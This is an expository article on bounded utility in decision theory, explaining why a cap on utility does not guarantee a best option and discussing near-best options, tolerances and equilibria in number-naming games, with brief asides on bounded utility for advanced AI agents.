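# Bounded utility and choices with no best option

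## Utility, upper bounds and best options

Bounded utility is the assumption, in decision theory, that there is a fixed limit to how good or bad any outcome can be for an agent. Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should act given what it believes and wants. It represents how much the agent wants an outcome by a number, called the outcome's utility. Even if utility is bounded, an agent may have no best option. Suppose an agent can name any number below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.999999, and receives that much utility. Whatever number it names, the number halfway between that and 1 was also available and would have been better.

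The game is a simplified form of one that Armstrong (2013) put to readers of an online forum in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*. In Armstrong's game, the agent names any number r greater than 0 and receives 1 − r utility from Omega, a stock figure in such puzzles who can grant unlimited utility. Naming r/2 always gives the agent more utility than naming r. Armstrong compared this with a second game, in which the agent names any whole number and receives that much utility. He argued that the problem in both games is the lack of a highest possible utility, whether or not the utilities have an upper bound.

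Armstrong's Omega also refunds any utility the agent loses while deciding, such as by taking time to specify a very small r, so impatience is no reason to stop. One commenter objected that an unlimited refund comes close to letting unbounded utility back in, and that it would be better to assume that naming a number loses no utility. The simplified game makes that assumption, which is a strong one because almost every real choice involves some such loss.

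### Expected utility and its scale

The payoffs in the game are utilities, not sums of money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, contemporary decision theorists mostly treat utility as a measure of preference rather than pleasure. An outcome has more utility for an agent than another if the agent prefers it. The preference can be selfish or generous, so someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners assigns the gift the higher utility.

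Preferences among sure things yield only an order, however. To find out how far apart two outcomes are, decision theorists ask about gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. It can have Bangkok for certain, or a lottery ticket that pays out either Cardiff or Amsterdam. Suppose the agent finds the two equally good when the ticket carries a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the ticket is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, all added up:

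1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

Since the agent is indifferent between the ticket and Bangkok, Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that if an agent's preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, utilities can be assigned so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the highest expected utility. Expected utility theory holds that rational choice requires taking the option with the highest expected utility.

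The 0 and the 1 in the example were arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have been at 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and neither scale is more correct than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) compares this to temperature, where multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the same temperature in Fahrenheit. So it means nothing to call Bangkok "four times as good" as Amsterdam. The ratio of differences, however, is the same on both scales. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

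Changing these ratios can change which option is best even when the order of the outcomes stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying the umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. Carrying the umbrella was halfway between the worst outcome and the best, but with the new numbers it is only a third of the way up. The two sets of numbers therefore represent different preferences, not the same preferences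 on different scales.

### Flat caps and asymptotic bounds

A utility function assigns a utility to every possible outcome. It is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed finite numbers. It is unbounded above if, for any number, some possible outcome has a utility greater than that number.

The height of the bound is arbitrary because the scale is. An agent whose utility stays below 1 and an agent whose utility stays below a million may have exactly the same preferences. But rescaling utility or adding a constant to it cannot remove the bound, and a bound affects which gambles an agent will accept. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0, the upper bound is 1, and the agent already has something worth 0.5. It will refuse to stake this on any gamble where losing means the worst outcome and the chance of winning is less than even, however good the prize. If an agent's utility is unbounded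 above, then for every chance of winning, however slim, some possible prize would be good enough for it to accept the gamble.

A utility function can be unbounded without assigning infinite utility to any outcome. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in defence of bounded utility, gave the example of an agent that counts paper clips, whose utility has no upper bound even though every particular heap of paper clips has a finite utility. Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal life with God outweighs every earthly loss, does rely on a single outcome of infinite value. Expected utility can still be infinite when every outcome has finite utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that this happens in the St Petersburg game, a series of coin tosses with only finite prizes.

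Utility can be bounded above in two ways, which lead to different behaviour. Let x be the amount the agent has of some good. Under a flat cap, utility rises to the bound and stays there. An example is min(x, 10), the smaller of x and 10, for which units after the tenth add nothing. Under an asymptotic bound, utility keeps rising towards the bound but never reaches it. An example is 1 − e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. Each unit adds about 37 per cent of what the previous one added, so the gains shrink very fast but never to zero. The table compares both with the square root of x, which has no bound.

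| Amount x | Flat cap: min(x, 10) | Asymptotic bound: 1 − e^(−x) | No bound: √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.993 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.999999998 | 4.47 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 minus about 4 × 10^(−44) | 10 |

(Each column has its own scale, so only comparisons down a column mean anything.)

The table includes the square root because people often mistake diminishing returns for a bound. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, as it does under the asymptotic bound, but the total still exceeds any given number if x is large enough. For example, it reaches 1,000 when x is a million.

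In a letter of 21 May 1728, included in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer tried to explain why no sensible person would pay a fortune to play that game. He first treated all sums above 2^24 (16,777,216) coins as equally good. He conceded that this was "not exactly just", because 100 million coins please a person more than 10 million, though not ten times more. He then supposed that the value of money grows with its square root. This met his objection, since more money always adds value, but the value no longer had an upper bound. A utility function that always increases but approaches a finite limit would have met the objection and kept the bound.

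### Maximum and supremum

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* treats "my utility function is bounded" as equivalent to "my utility function has a maximum and minimum value". When x is at least 0, this is true for min(x, 10) but false for 1 − e^(−x), which is bounded but has no maximum.

The maximum of a set of numbers is the largest number in the set. The closed interval from 0 to 1, which contains all the numbers from 0 to 1 including both ends, has a maximum of 1. If 1 is removed, the remaining set has no maximum, because for every number in it there is a larger one. For example, the set contains 0.99, but also 0.995, 0.9975, and so on without end.

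Both sets have a supremum, which is the lowest number that no member of the set exceeds. The supremum is 1 for both the closed interval and the interval without its endpoint. In the latter, no member exceeds 1, but some member exceeds any lower number. For example, 0.999 is not the supremum because 0.9995 is in the set. Only the closed interval attains its supremum, meaning that 1 is a member of the set.

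The same terms apply to choices. Each available option has a utility, or an expected utility if its result is uncertain, and these numbers form a set. An option whose utility equals the supremum of this set is a best option, perhaps tied with others. If there is no such option, every option is worse than some other, and the agent faces a no-best-option problem. This never happens with a finite list of options, but it does happen in the game of naming a number below 1, where the supremum is 1 and no permitted answer attains it.

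The upper bound applies to the utility function over all possible outcomes, while the supremum depends on which options are available, so the two can differ. If an agent with utility 1 − e^(−x) can take any amount x of the good, the supremum of its options is 1, the same as its bound, and no amount attains it. If only 100 units are available, the supremum falls slightly to 1 − e^(−100), and taking all 100 units attains it. An agent with the flat cap has a best option even when the supply is unlimited, since 10 units is a best choice and so is any larger amount.

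### Two meanings of "bounded agent"

The phrase "bounded agent" can mean an agent with bounded utility, but in much of economics and computer science it means an agent whose thinking uses scarce time, memory or energy. In *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1998) studied players of the second kind, whom they called boundedly rational. Each player tries every action once, in reality or in imagination, and then picks the one that had the best consequence. This procedure limits how the players decide but puts no upper bound on how much they can gain.

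Bounded utility and limited computation can each occur without the other. A chess player who counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0 has bounded utility, however fast she can think. A trader who values every extra pound as much as the last, and has ten minutes to decide, has limited computation but unbounded utility. Both properties occur in Armstrong's *Higher than the most high* (2013), where Omega asks two players to name a whole number in private and gives 1 utility to whoever names the higher number and nothing to the other. The players' utility is capped, but when Armstrong calls them "bounded agents" he means that they are finite reasoners, who must try to compute an enormous number without falling into an endless loop. The terms "agent with bounded utility" and "agent with limited computation" avoid this confusion.

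### Three open questions

A cap on utility does not guarantee a best option. One might hope it would, because the best-known paradoxes of choice involve payoffs that grow without limit. But in the game of naming a number below 1, utility is bounded and still no choice is best. This single contrived game does not settle how common the problem is, or what a cap does guarantee when no option is best.

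A commenter on *Higher than the most high* noted that an agent with limited computation could move along a sequence of ever better options, approaching an optimum it never reaches, but this leaves open when the agent should stop. Another forum reader answered Armstrong's original game by proposing to name one divided by an astronomically large number, "cash in my utilon, and move on with my life". (A utilon is one unit of utility.) The attitude is sensible, but as long as naming a smaller number takes no extra effort, the theory gives no reason to stop at that one. The time and effort spent searching and thinking might provide a reason.

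One argument for giving advanced agents, and advanced AI systems in particular, bounded utility comes from *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009). De Blanc considered an artificial agent that interacts repeatedly with an environment it is unsure about and takes every computable hypothesis about that environment into account. He proved that if the agent's utility is unbounded, the expected utility of each of its possible policies is undefined, so the agent cannot rank them by expected utility. The proof rests on several assumptions, one of which de Blanc himself described as perhaps "not-so-plausible". A bound prevents this problem, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. However, a critic of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that an agent nearing its bound would care less and less about every new thing. This could be a defect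 or a safeguard in a very powerful machine.

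## Why a cap on utility does not supply a best option

Neither of Armstrong's two games has a best answer, because neither has a highest available utility. In one, naming any whole number n gives n utility, so utility has no cap. In the other, naming any r above 0 gives 1 − r, so utility is always below 1. In *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, Armstrong therefore blamed "unbounded options" rather than unbounded utility. That phrase can mislead, because an infinite set of options can include a best one. For example, allowing r = 0 in the capped game would give the agent one more option, and that option would be best.

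The same diagnosis came up in the discussion of *The Number Choosing Game* (2016), a forum post by casebash. In the game, the player names any finite number x and gains x utility. When a reader objected that the puzzle depended on unbounded utility, casebash changed the rules so that the player may name any number below 100. Now 99 is worse than 99.9, which is worse than 99.99. As in Armstrong's games, a refund covers the time spent speaking.

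In both capped games, the rules exclude the ideal answer. But there can also be no best option when every answer is allowed. Suppose an agent chooses a number t from 0 to 1, inclusive, and receives t utility if t is below 1 but nothing if t is exactly 1. For any choice below 1, a larger number still below 1 would be better, but choosing 1 yields nothing. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, called a pattern of this kind "discontinuity at infinity", in which a sequence of choices converges to a limit choice whose utility is much lower than the limit of the utilities in the sequence.

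### Capping utility without changing the order

These games illustrate a general result. If a choice has unbounded utilities and no best option, replacing each utility u with arctan(u), the angle in radians whose tangent is u, makes the utilities bounded but still leaves no best option. Arctan always increases, so the options stay in the same order, but its values stay between −π/2 and π/2, or about −1.571 and 1.571. In the game of naming a whole number, the answers 1, 10 and 1,000 then have utilities of about 0.785, 1.471 and 1.570.

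The new utility function is bounded, but the agent still has no best option. Under the old function u, every option a had an alternative b with higher utility. Since arctan is strictly increasing, arctan(u(b)) is higher than arctan(u(a)), so the agent still prefers b to a. The same reasoning works for any strictly increasing function, bounded or not. Likewise, an option that was best under the old utilities remains best under the new ones. Whether a best option exists among sure outcomes depends only on how the agent ranks them, not on whether utility is capped.

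Taking the arctangent does change the agent's preferences about risk, which rescaling the utilities would not do. Under the original utilities, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 50, so the agent prefers it to a sure 10. Under the new utilities, the gamble is worth about 0.78 and the sure 10 about 1.47, so the agent prefers the sure 10.

The 1 − r game is equivalent to an unbounded one for an agent that must simply name a number, but not for one that is offered lotteries over the answers. One commenter on Armstrong's post overlooked this difference and called the games "obviously isomorphic", meaning that they have the same structure. The commenter wrote r as 1/s, so that the agent names a large s instead of a small r, and then multiplied the payoff by s/(1 − r), which turns it into s. This preserves the ranking of the answers, but a legitimate change of scale multiplies every utility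 by the same number, and this multiplier is 4 when s is 2 and about 11 when s is 10.

A cap on utility can supply a best option in some risky choices because it changes attitudes to risk. In another game from *The Number Choosing Game*, the player starts with 100 utility and can commit to any number of coin flips. Each head triples the utility, and a single tail reduces it to 0. The expected utility of k flips is 100 × 1.5^k, so it rises with every extra flip. If the agent's utility is instead the arctangent of these payoffs, not flipping is worth about 1.56, one flip about 0.78 and two flips about 0.39, so the agent should not flip. Any other bounded utility function that gives 0 to losing everything and a positive value to keeping the 100 also yields a best number of flips, because k flips are worth at most B/2^k, where B is the upper bound, and this shrinks towards 0 as k grows. A cap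 can therefore help when bigger prizes come only with ever smaller probabilities, but not when a better option is always available for certain.

### Leaving the answer to chance

Perhaps the agent should not name a particular number at all, but draw one at random. In the 1 − r game this never helps. Suppose the agent draws r from some probability distribution with average m. Its expected utility is 1 − m. Every possible r is above 0, so m is above 0 too, and the agent could have named m/2 for certain. That would have given it

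1 − m/2

which is higher by m/2. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin between 0.1 and 0.001 has an average r of 0.0505 and an expected utility of 0.9495. Naming 0.02525 outright yields 0.97475. If the distribution has such a long tail that its average is infinite, the agent does far worse, because very large values of r bring very large losses.

The argument extends to every choice in which the options' utilities have a finite supremum that no option attains. Each option falls short of the supremum by some positive amount, and an average of positive amounts is positive, so a random choice among the options has an expected utility below the supremum. Some option therefore has a utility higher than that expected utility, and the agent could pick it for certain.

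Choosing at random is more tempting when utility has no cap. Wei Dai, a commenter on Armstrong's post, proposed answering the whole-number game with a random number whose expected value is infinite. One method from the discussion is to write down a 1 and then flip a coin repeatedly, adding a 0 for every head and stopping at the first tail. The expected value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 10 + 1/8 × 100 and so on. Each term is five times the one before, so the sum is infinite, although the number named is finite with probability 1. Armstrong answered that the agent could use the same method and add 1 to the result, which is better however the coins fall. The two disagreed about whether one infinite expectation can be better than another in general. A cap on utility avoids that dispute by making every expected utility finite, but the agent still has no best lottery.

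### What does guarantee a best option

The standard guarantee of a best option is the extreme value theorem, which Bernard Bolzano proved in the 1830s in a work that remained unpublished until 1930. In its simplest form, the theorem is that a continuous function on a closed and bounded interval has a maximum. Here "bounded" means that the numbers labelling the options lie between two fixed values, not that utility does. "Closed" means that if a sequence of options approaches a limit, that limit is also an option. A continuous function has no sudden jumps, but utility can jump upwards at a limit and still have a maximum, as long as it never suddenly drops there. This weaker condition, called upper semi-continuity, requires the option at the limit to be at least as good as the level the utilities in the sequence approach.

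The proof starts with a sequence of options whose utilities approach the supremum. Because the options lie within fixed limits, some subsequence converges to a point. Because the set of options is closed, that point is itself an option. Because utility does not suddenly drop at that point, the option's utility is at least the supremum. No option's utility can exceed the supremum, so this option attains it and is best.

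Each of the examples breaks one of these conditions:

| The agent chooses | Its utility | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| any whole number n | n | the options have no upper limit |
| any r above 0 | 1 − r | 0 is not an option |
| any number below 100 | the number itself | 100 is not an option |
| any t from 0 to 1 | t, but 0 if t = 1 | utility drops suddenly at t = 1 |
| any amount x of a good, from 0 up | 1 − e^(−x) | the options have no upper limit |

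(The second and third games also allow numbers that are very bad for the agent, without limit, but removing those would not help.)

A missing endpoint and an unlimited range can be the same defect under different labels. In the 1 − r game, an agent could name s = 1/r instead of r, so that r = 0.001 becomes s = 1,000. As r falls from 1 towards the missing 0, s rises from 1 without limit.

Economists who assume bounded utility still add these conditions. In *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, Engh (2026) studies an agent that has to pay for information about the world before acting. His model puts an upper limit on utility, but to show that the agent has a best policy, he also assumes that utility is upper semi-continuous and that the set of actions is compact, which for sets of real numbers means closed and bounded. The agent chooses the probability of taking each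 action, and the result still holds because the set of all probability distributions over a compact set is also compact.

Engh pointed out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If an agent can name any r from 0 up and receives 1 − r, its options have no upper limit, but 0 is best. A best option can also exist despite a sudden drop in utility if something better is available elsewhere. *Continuity Conditions Weaker than Lower Semi-Continuity* (Westerhout, Guo and Nguyen, 2025) surveys more than twenty weaker conditions. It deals with minima, but turning a function upside down gives the same results for maxima. On a compact set, one of the conditions holds exactly when a best option exists. It requires every option x to have a neighbourhood in which nothing is better than some available option y, which may be far from x. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover a compact set,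 so the agent needs to compare only finitely many y's, and the best of them is best overall. The vanishing prize fails this test at t = 1, because every neighbourhood of 1 contains options with utilities as close to 1 as one likes, and no option is at least as good as all of them.

None of this requires utilities. Tian and Zhou (1992), in *Transfer Method for Characterizing the Existence of Maximal Elements of Binary Relations*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a maximal element to exist that apply directly to comparisons between options. These conditions do not involve utility numbers, so they cannot include a cap on them.

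One reader of *The Number Choosing Game* found the puzzle unremarkable, on the grounds that linear programming already deals with it. In linear programming, one maximises a quantity subject to constraints such as "x is at most 100". A problem can have three outcomes: no solution meets the constraints, there is an optimum, or the quantity can grow without limit. The reader argued that a rational agent should mark the game as unsolvable and move on. This fits the version where the player can name any number. In the version with numbers below 100, the quantity cannot grow without limit, yet there is still no optimum. This outcome never arises in linear programming, which permits the constraint "at most 100" but not "less than 100". Its sets of options are therefore always closed, so a cap on the quantity guarantees an optimum as long as some solution exists. People used to such problems may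 expect caps to guarantee an optimum in general.

### Adding the missing answer, or removing some

A reader of casebash's post proposed 99.999…, with the nines repeating forever, as the best option, but that number equals 100, which the rules forbid. The same reader had also suggested 100 minus an infinitely small amount. No real number fits that description. Some extended number systems contain such quantities, but they still have no largest number below 100. If δ is infinitely small, so is δ/2, and 100 − δ/2 is greater than 100 − δ.

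Another reader suggested limiting the length of the answer, which works better. If the player may give at most five digits after the decimal point, the best number below 100 is 99.99999. But this fix doesn't depend on the cap on utility, because a player who may name any whole number of at most five digits, and whose payoffs have no other limit, also has a best answer, 99,999. Armstrong's own solution is similar, since it relies on the fact that a physical agent can consider only finitely many plans in a given time.

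That reader's preferred fix was to let the agent submit an infinite sequence of increasingly good answers, such as 99, 99.9, 99.99. The sequence counts as optimal if, for any permitted answer, it contains one at least as good. Such sequences exist, but the game accepts only one number, and the proposal doesn't specify which number in the sequence to submit.

### When a flat cap works

Unlike an asymptotic bound, a flat cap sometimes creates a best option. Suppose an agent may draw any amount of water below 100 litres and values the water only up to the capacity of its tank. If the tank holds 90 litres, 90 litres is a best choice and so is 95. If the tank holds 100 litres, there is no best choice, because no permitted amount fills the tank. A flat cap guarantees a best option only if some available option is certain to reach it.

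Certainty is a demanding condition. A commenter on *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* suggested a game in which the agent names a whole number n, and then goes to Hell with probability 1/n and to Heaven otherwise. Give Hell a utility of 0 and Heaven a utility of 1. The utility function now has only two values, and Heaven attains the higher one, so there is no unreachable limit among the outcomes. But the expected utility of naming n is

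(1/n) × 0 + (1 − 1/n) × 1 = 1 − 1/n

and this always rises with n. Naming 1,000 gives 0.999, and naming 2,000 gives 0.9995. It is the 1 − r game again, with r equal to 1/n. The agent's options are lotteries, and although the best outcome is as good as anything can be, no lottery on offer makes it certain.

Armstrong thought that capped games were the most relevant to practice, and described a machine that faces a similar problem. It gets utility 1 if it makes one paper clip and then turns itself off, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it can inspect and mend its work any finite number of times without losing utility, and that each inspection makes it slightly more probable, but never certain, that it has made a proper paper clip. Inspecting once more before turning off is then always better than turning off now, but inspecting for ever is worst of all, because a machine that never turns off gets 0.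 A sceptical reader replied that nobody would want to build such a machine. Another reader answered that a designer might naively add the shutdown as a safety measure, to stop the machine from filling the universe with paper clips. The sceptic also said that the problem disappears if the machine doesn't have to turn itself off, which is right, because it would then lose nothing by inspecting for ever.

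### Finitely many levels of expected utility

The game with Heaven and Hell leaves an agent with no best option even if its outcomes have only finitely many levels of utility. Another commenter pointed out that an agent could instead recognise only finitely many levels of expected utility. It could, for example, divide the scale from 0 to 1 into a hundred equal steps and treat everything within a step as equally good. Every n from 100 up gives an expected utility of at least 0.99, which falls in the top step, so the agent can name 100 and no other choice would be better. Such an agent always has a best option, because a finite set of levels has a highest member.

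The drawback is that the agent no longer satisfies the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on preferences. A commenter noted this but did not name the condition that fails, which is independence. If an agent prefers A to B, independence requires it to prefer a lottery with some chance of A to an otherwise identical lottery with the same chance of B, because the parts the lotteries share should not affect the choice.

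Suppose the agent's fate is decided by drawing one of 2,000 equally likely tickets, each marked "Heaven" or "Hell". If the agent names 1,000, two tickets are marked "Hell". If it names 2,000, only one is. The two lotteries can share 1,999 tickets, one for Hell and 1,998 for Heaven, so that they differ only in the last ticket, which is for Hell if the agent names 1,000 and for Heaven if it names 2,000. The agent prefers Heaven to Hell, so by independence it must prefer to name 2,000. This contradicts its indifference between the two answers, which are both in its top step.

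Finer steps do not avoid the conflict. There are infinitely many values of n but only finitely many levels, so some value n must share a level with a larger value m. The two lotteries differ only in a chance of 1/n − 1/m, which leads to Hell under n and to Heaven under m, so independence again requires a strict preference for m. Any agent that prefers Heaven to Hell and recognises only finitely many levels of expected utility therefore violates independence somewhere.

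This agent is indifferent even between risks it can tell apart. With a hundred steps, it does not care whether its chance of Hell is one in a hundred or one in a billion, even if it gives up nothing by choosing the safer option. Its violation of independence therefore can't be defended on the grounds that real agents cannot perceive tiny differences in risk. An agent can avoid this indifference by keeping its exact preferences and accepting an option within a chosen tolerance of the supremum. It would still choose the safer of the two lotteries if they were the only options.

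### Whether every answer is irrational

If rational choice means choosing the option with the highest expected utility, no answer to these games is rational. Casebash drew this conclusion and argued that perfect rationality is impossible in such games, where a more rational agent is always possible. The claim concerned logical possibility in an imaginary world. Casebash accepted that in the actual universe some answer best balances the time spent speaking against the utility gained.

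A reader of *The Number Choosing Game* objected that its conclusion depends on defining "rational" as "always taking the optimal action". The reader saw no reason to adopt that definition, since one choice can be more rational than another even if none is most rational. Another proposal was to call an agent perfect if it takes a best option whenever there is one, so that any choice is acceptable when there isn't. Casebash objected to this in *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* (2016), arguing that if any arbitrary stopping point is good enough, an agent that stops at 999 counts as perfectly rational even though it could have had a million just as easily.

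Philosophers of religion have a version of this dispute about how a perfect being could choose a world to create if there is a better world for every possible one. *The Unreal Problem of No Best World* argues that at least one of the puzzle's assumptions about rationality is invalid in such cases, and concludes that ideally rational agents face no problem of rational choice there. This is plausible for blame, since it is odd to fault an agent for not doing what no agent could do. But casebash's example shows that we should not excuse every answer equally, because 999 and a million are not equally good answers.

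An agent whose preferences have no top option can still pick something, but its choice does not reveal what it wanted most. For example, an agent that stops at 0.99 in the 1 − r game may still prefer 0.995 when someone offers it the two side by side.

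## How close to the limit an agent with bounded utility can come

A cap on utility limits how much an agent loses by settling for less, though it does not create a best option. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) imagined that God offers to let you live for any finite time you name. You always prefer a longer life, so no answer is best. They argued that if your utility is bounded, there is still some useful but vague advice, because picking a very large number will bring you very close to the lowest upper bound on your utility. If every extra year adds as much utility as the one before, this advice is unavailable unless someone simply stipulates a threshold. You can then only rank the options, with two years better than one and three better than two.

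How large a number an agent needs to choose depends on how fast its utility approaches its bound. Suppose the utility of living T years is 1 − e^(−T/100). Then 691 years gives a utility of 0.999, and 1,382 years gives 0.999999. If the utility is T/(T + 100) instead, it takes 99,900 years to reach 0.999 and almost 100 million to reach 0.999999. Both functions start at 0 and stay below 1, but a number that is large enough for the first agent can be far too small for the second. Either agent can calculate a number that brings its utility as close to 1 as it likes. An agent whose utility is T can't do this, because its utility has no upper bound.

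### Near-best options

When the available utilities have a finite supremum, S, an option is near-best if its utility falls short of S by no more than a chosen tolerance, ε. A near-best option exists for every ε above 0. Because S is the least upper bound of the utilities, S − ε is not an upper bound, so some option's utility must exceed S − ε.

The proof does not require the set of options to be closed or utility to be continuous, so it covers all the capped games that have no best option. In the 1 − r game, naming r = ε is near-best. If the agent may name any number below 100, then 100 − ε is near-best. The proof also covers the game in which the prize vanishes at t = 1, although the agent must be careful to keep t below 1.

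If the available utilities have no upper limit, every option falls short of some other option by more than the tolerance ε, however large ε is. For any option with utility u, there is another with a utility above u + ε, because otherwise u + ε would be an upper limit.

Bounded utility guarantees near-best options in every choice, including choices between lotteries, because a lottery's expected utility cannot lie outside the bounds. An agent with unbounded utility also has near-best options in any choice with a finite supremum, such as a choice of any sum below £100. Even when near-best options exist, an agent that does not know how its options compare may be unable to tell which ones they are.

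### What a tolerance is worth

Because the scale of utility is arbitrary, an ε of 0.001 means nothing until the scale is fixed. Give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. A lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise then has an expected utility of p. A shortfall of 0.001 is therefore worth a 0.1 per cent chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. An agent with this tolerance gives up no more than the owner of 1,000 lottery tickets, all marked "best", who lets someone replace one of them with a ticket marked "worst", before one of the 1,000 is drawn. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the same tolerance would be 1. (If utility only approaches its upper bound, no outcome is best, but an outcome very close to the bound can stand in for it.)

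Whether 0.001 is a small tolerance depends on the worst outcome. Van Inwagen (2024), in *Improvable Creations*, imagined the Devil asking a mother, Susan, to pick any probability above 0, which he then makes the probability that her son comes to a bad end. If the bad end has utility 0 and safety has utility 1, this is the 1 − r game. A tolerance of 0.001 would allow Susan to pick one in a thousand. Few parents would call that good enough when they could just as easily pick one in a billion.

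This suggests that any tolerance is arbitrary, because a stricter one is always available. *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1994) raises a similar difficulty for a creator that discards the worse half of the worlds it finds acceptable before choosing among the rest. If the creator has enough reason to do this once, it has enough reason to do it again, so it never creates anything. Likewise, any reason an agent has to replace ε with ε/2 seems to be a reason to replace ε/2 with ε/4.

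With bounded utility, however, the reason gets weaker at each step. An agent that is already within ε of the supremum can gain at most ε from all further improvements combined. By contrast, if an agent gets n utility for naming n, each doubling of its number adds more than all the earlier doublings from 1 combined. A bound therefore makes the choice of tolerance matter less, though the choice remains just as arbitrary. If two people disagree about whether Susan should say one in a million or one in a billion, the difference between their answers is less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm to her son.

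Small shortfalls can still add up. If Susan had to answer the Devil once a day and picked one in 1,000 every time, her son would have about a 63 per cent chance of coming to a bad end within 1,000 days. If she instead started at one in 2,000 and halved her answer each day, the daily probabilities would never add up to more than one in 1,000, however long the Devil kept asking.

### Gambles that a bound makes worth refusing

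A bound on utility creates a best option in some gambles, such as casebash's triple-or-nothing coin flips. With the arctangent as its utility function, the agent did best not to flip at all, but some flips can still be worth taking when utility is bounded. Suppose the prizes are units of a good rather than units of utility, and the agent starts with 100 units.

Give the agent the bounded utility function u = 1 − e^(−x/1000), where x is the number of units it ends up with.

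| Flips planned | Units if all are heads | Chance of all heads | Expected units | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 300 | 1/2 | 150 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 900 | 1/4 | 225 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1/8 | 337.5 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 1/16 | 506.25 | 0.062 |

Two flips is the best plan. The third flip would triple the prize from 900 to 2,700 units but raise its utility only from 0.593 to 0.933, too little to make up for halving the chance of winning.

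The agent's stopping point follows from a short calculation. Suppose it holds x units, and write q for e^(−x/1000). Stopping gives it 1 − q. One more flip gives it half of 1 − q³, which equals

½ (1 − q)(1 + q + q²)

Flipping is therefore better exactly when 1 + q + q² is greater than 2. This is true when q is above about 0.618, so x is below about 481. The agent therefore flips at 100 and 300 units and stops at 900.

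A bound does not necessarily make the agent cautious. If a million replaces the 1,000 in the utility function, the agent keeps flipping until it has more than about 481,000 units. Starting from 100, that takes eight heads in a row, so it loses everything in 255 cases out of 256. This is still its best plan, with an expected utility of about 0.0019, against 0.0001 for keeping the 100 units. Utility has the same upper bound as before, but it levels off only at amounts far larger than the agent's starting 100 units.

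### Two players who each want the higher number

A near-best option always exists for a single agent with bounded utility and a fixed set of options. But when two agents choose against each other, there may be no pair of choices that is near-best for both. In the duel in Armstrong's *Higher than the most high*, for example, only the player who names the higher integer gets 1 utility. Armstrong did not say what happens in a tie, but a commenter guessed that each player would get half.

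With that rule, the game differs only in scale from one Abraham Wald published in 1945, in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 if they tie. Capraro and Scarsini (2012), in *Existence of equilibria in countable games*, called Wald's game the best-known example of a countable game with no equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε in this way.

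In Armstrong's version, there is no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/2. Suppose Ann and Bob have each chosen a strategy. Their payoffs add up to at most 1, so at least one of them expects no more than 1/2. Say this is Ann. Bob is certain to name some integer, so the probability that his integer is below N approaches 1 as N grows. For any small number δ, Ann can therefore find an N that wins with a probability of at least 1 − δ. By naming it, she gains at least

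(1 − δ) − 1/2 = 1/2 − δ

If ε is below 1/2, a small enough δ makes this gain larger than ε. So whatever strategies the players choose, one of them could gain more than ε by switching. The threshold of 1/2 cannot be raised, because if both players name 1 and share the prize, neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching.

Ann has a near-best reply to anything Bob might do, as the proof for a single agent implies. But her reply gives Bob a reason to change his number. Suppose Bob uses the coin-flipping method from the whole-number game, adding a 0 for every head. His number has infinite expected value, but Ann can beat it with probability 1,023/1,024 by naming ten billion. If Bob expected that, he would name ten billion and one.

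Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) proved in *All Games Have Equilibria* that every game with bounded utilities has an equilibrium if players may use a wider class of random strategies. In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Khan and colleagues require this only for finitely many events. A player can then give each integer a probability of 0 and still be certain to name one. Any particular integer loses to such a strategy with probability 1, so the opponent gains nothing by switching to one.

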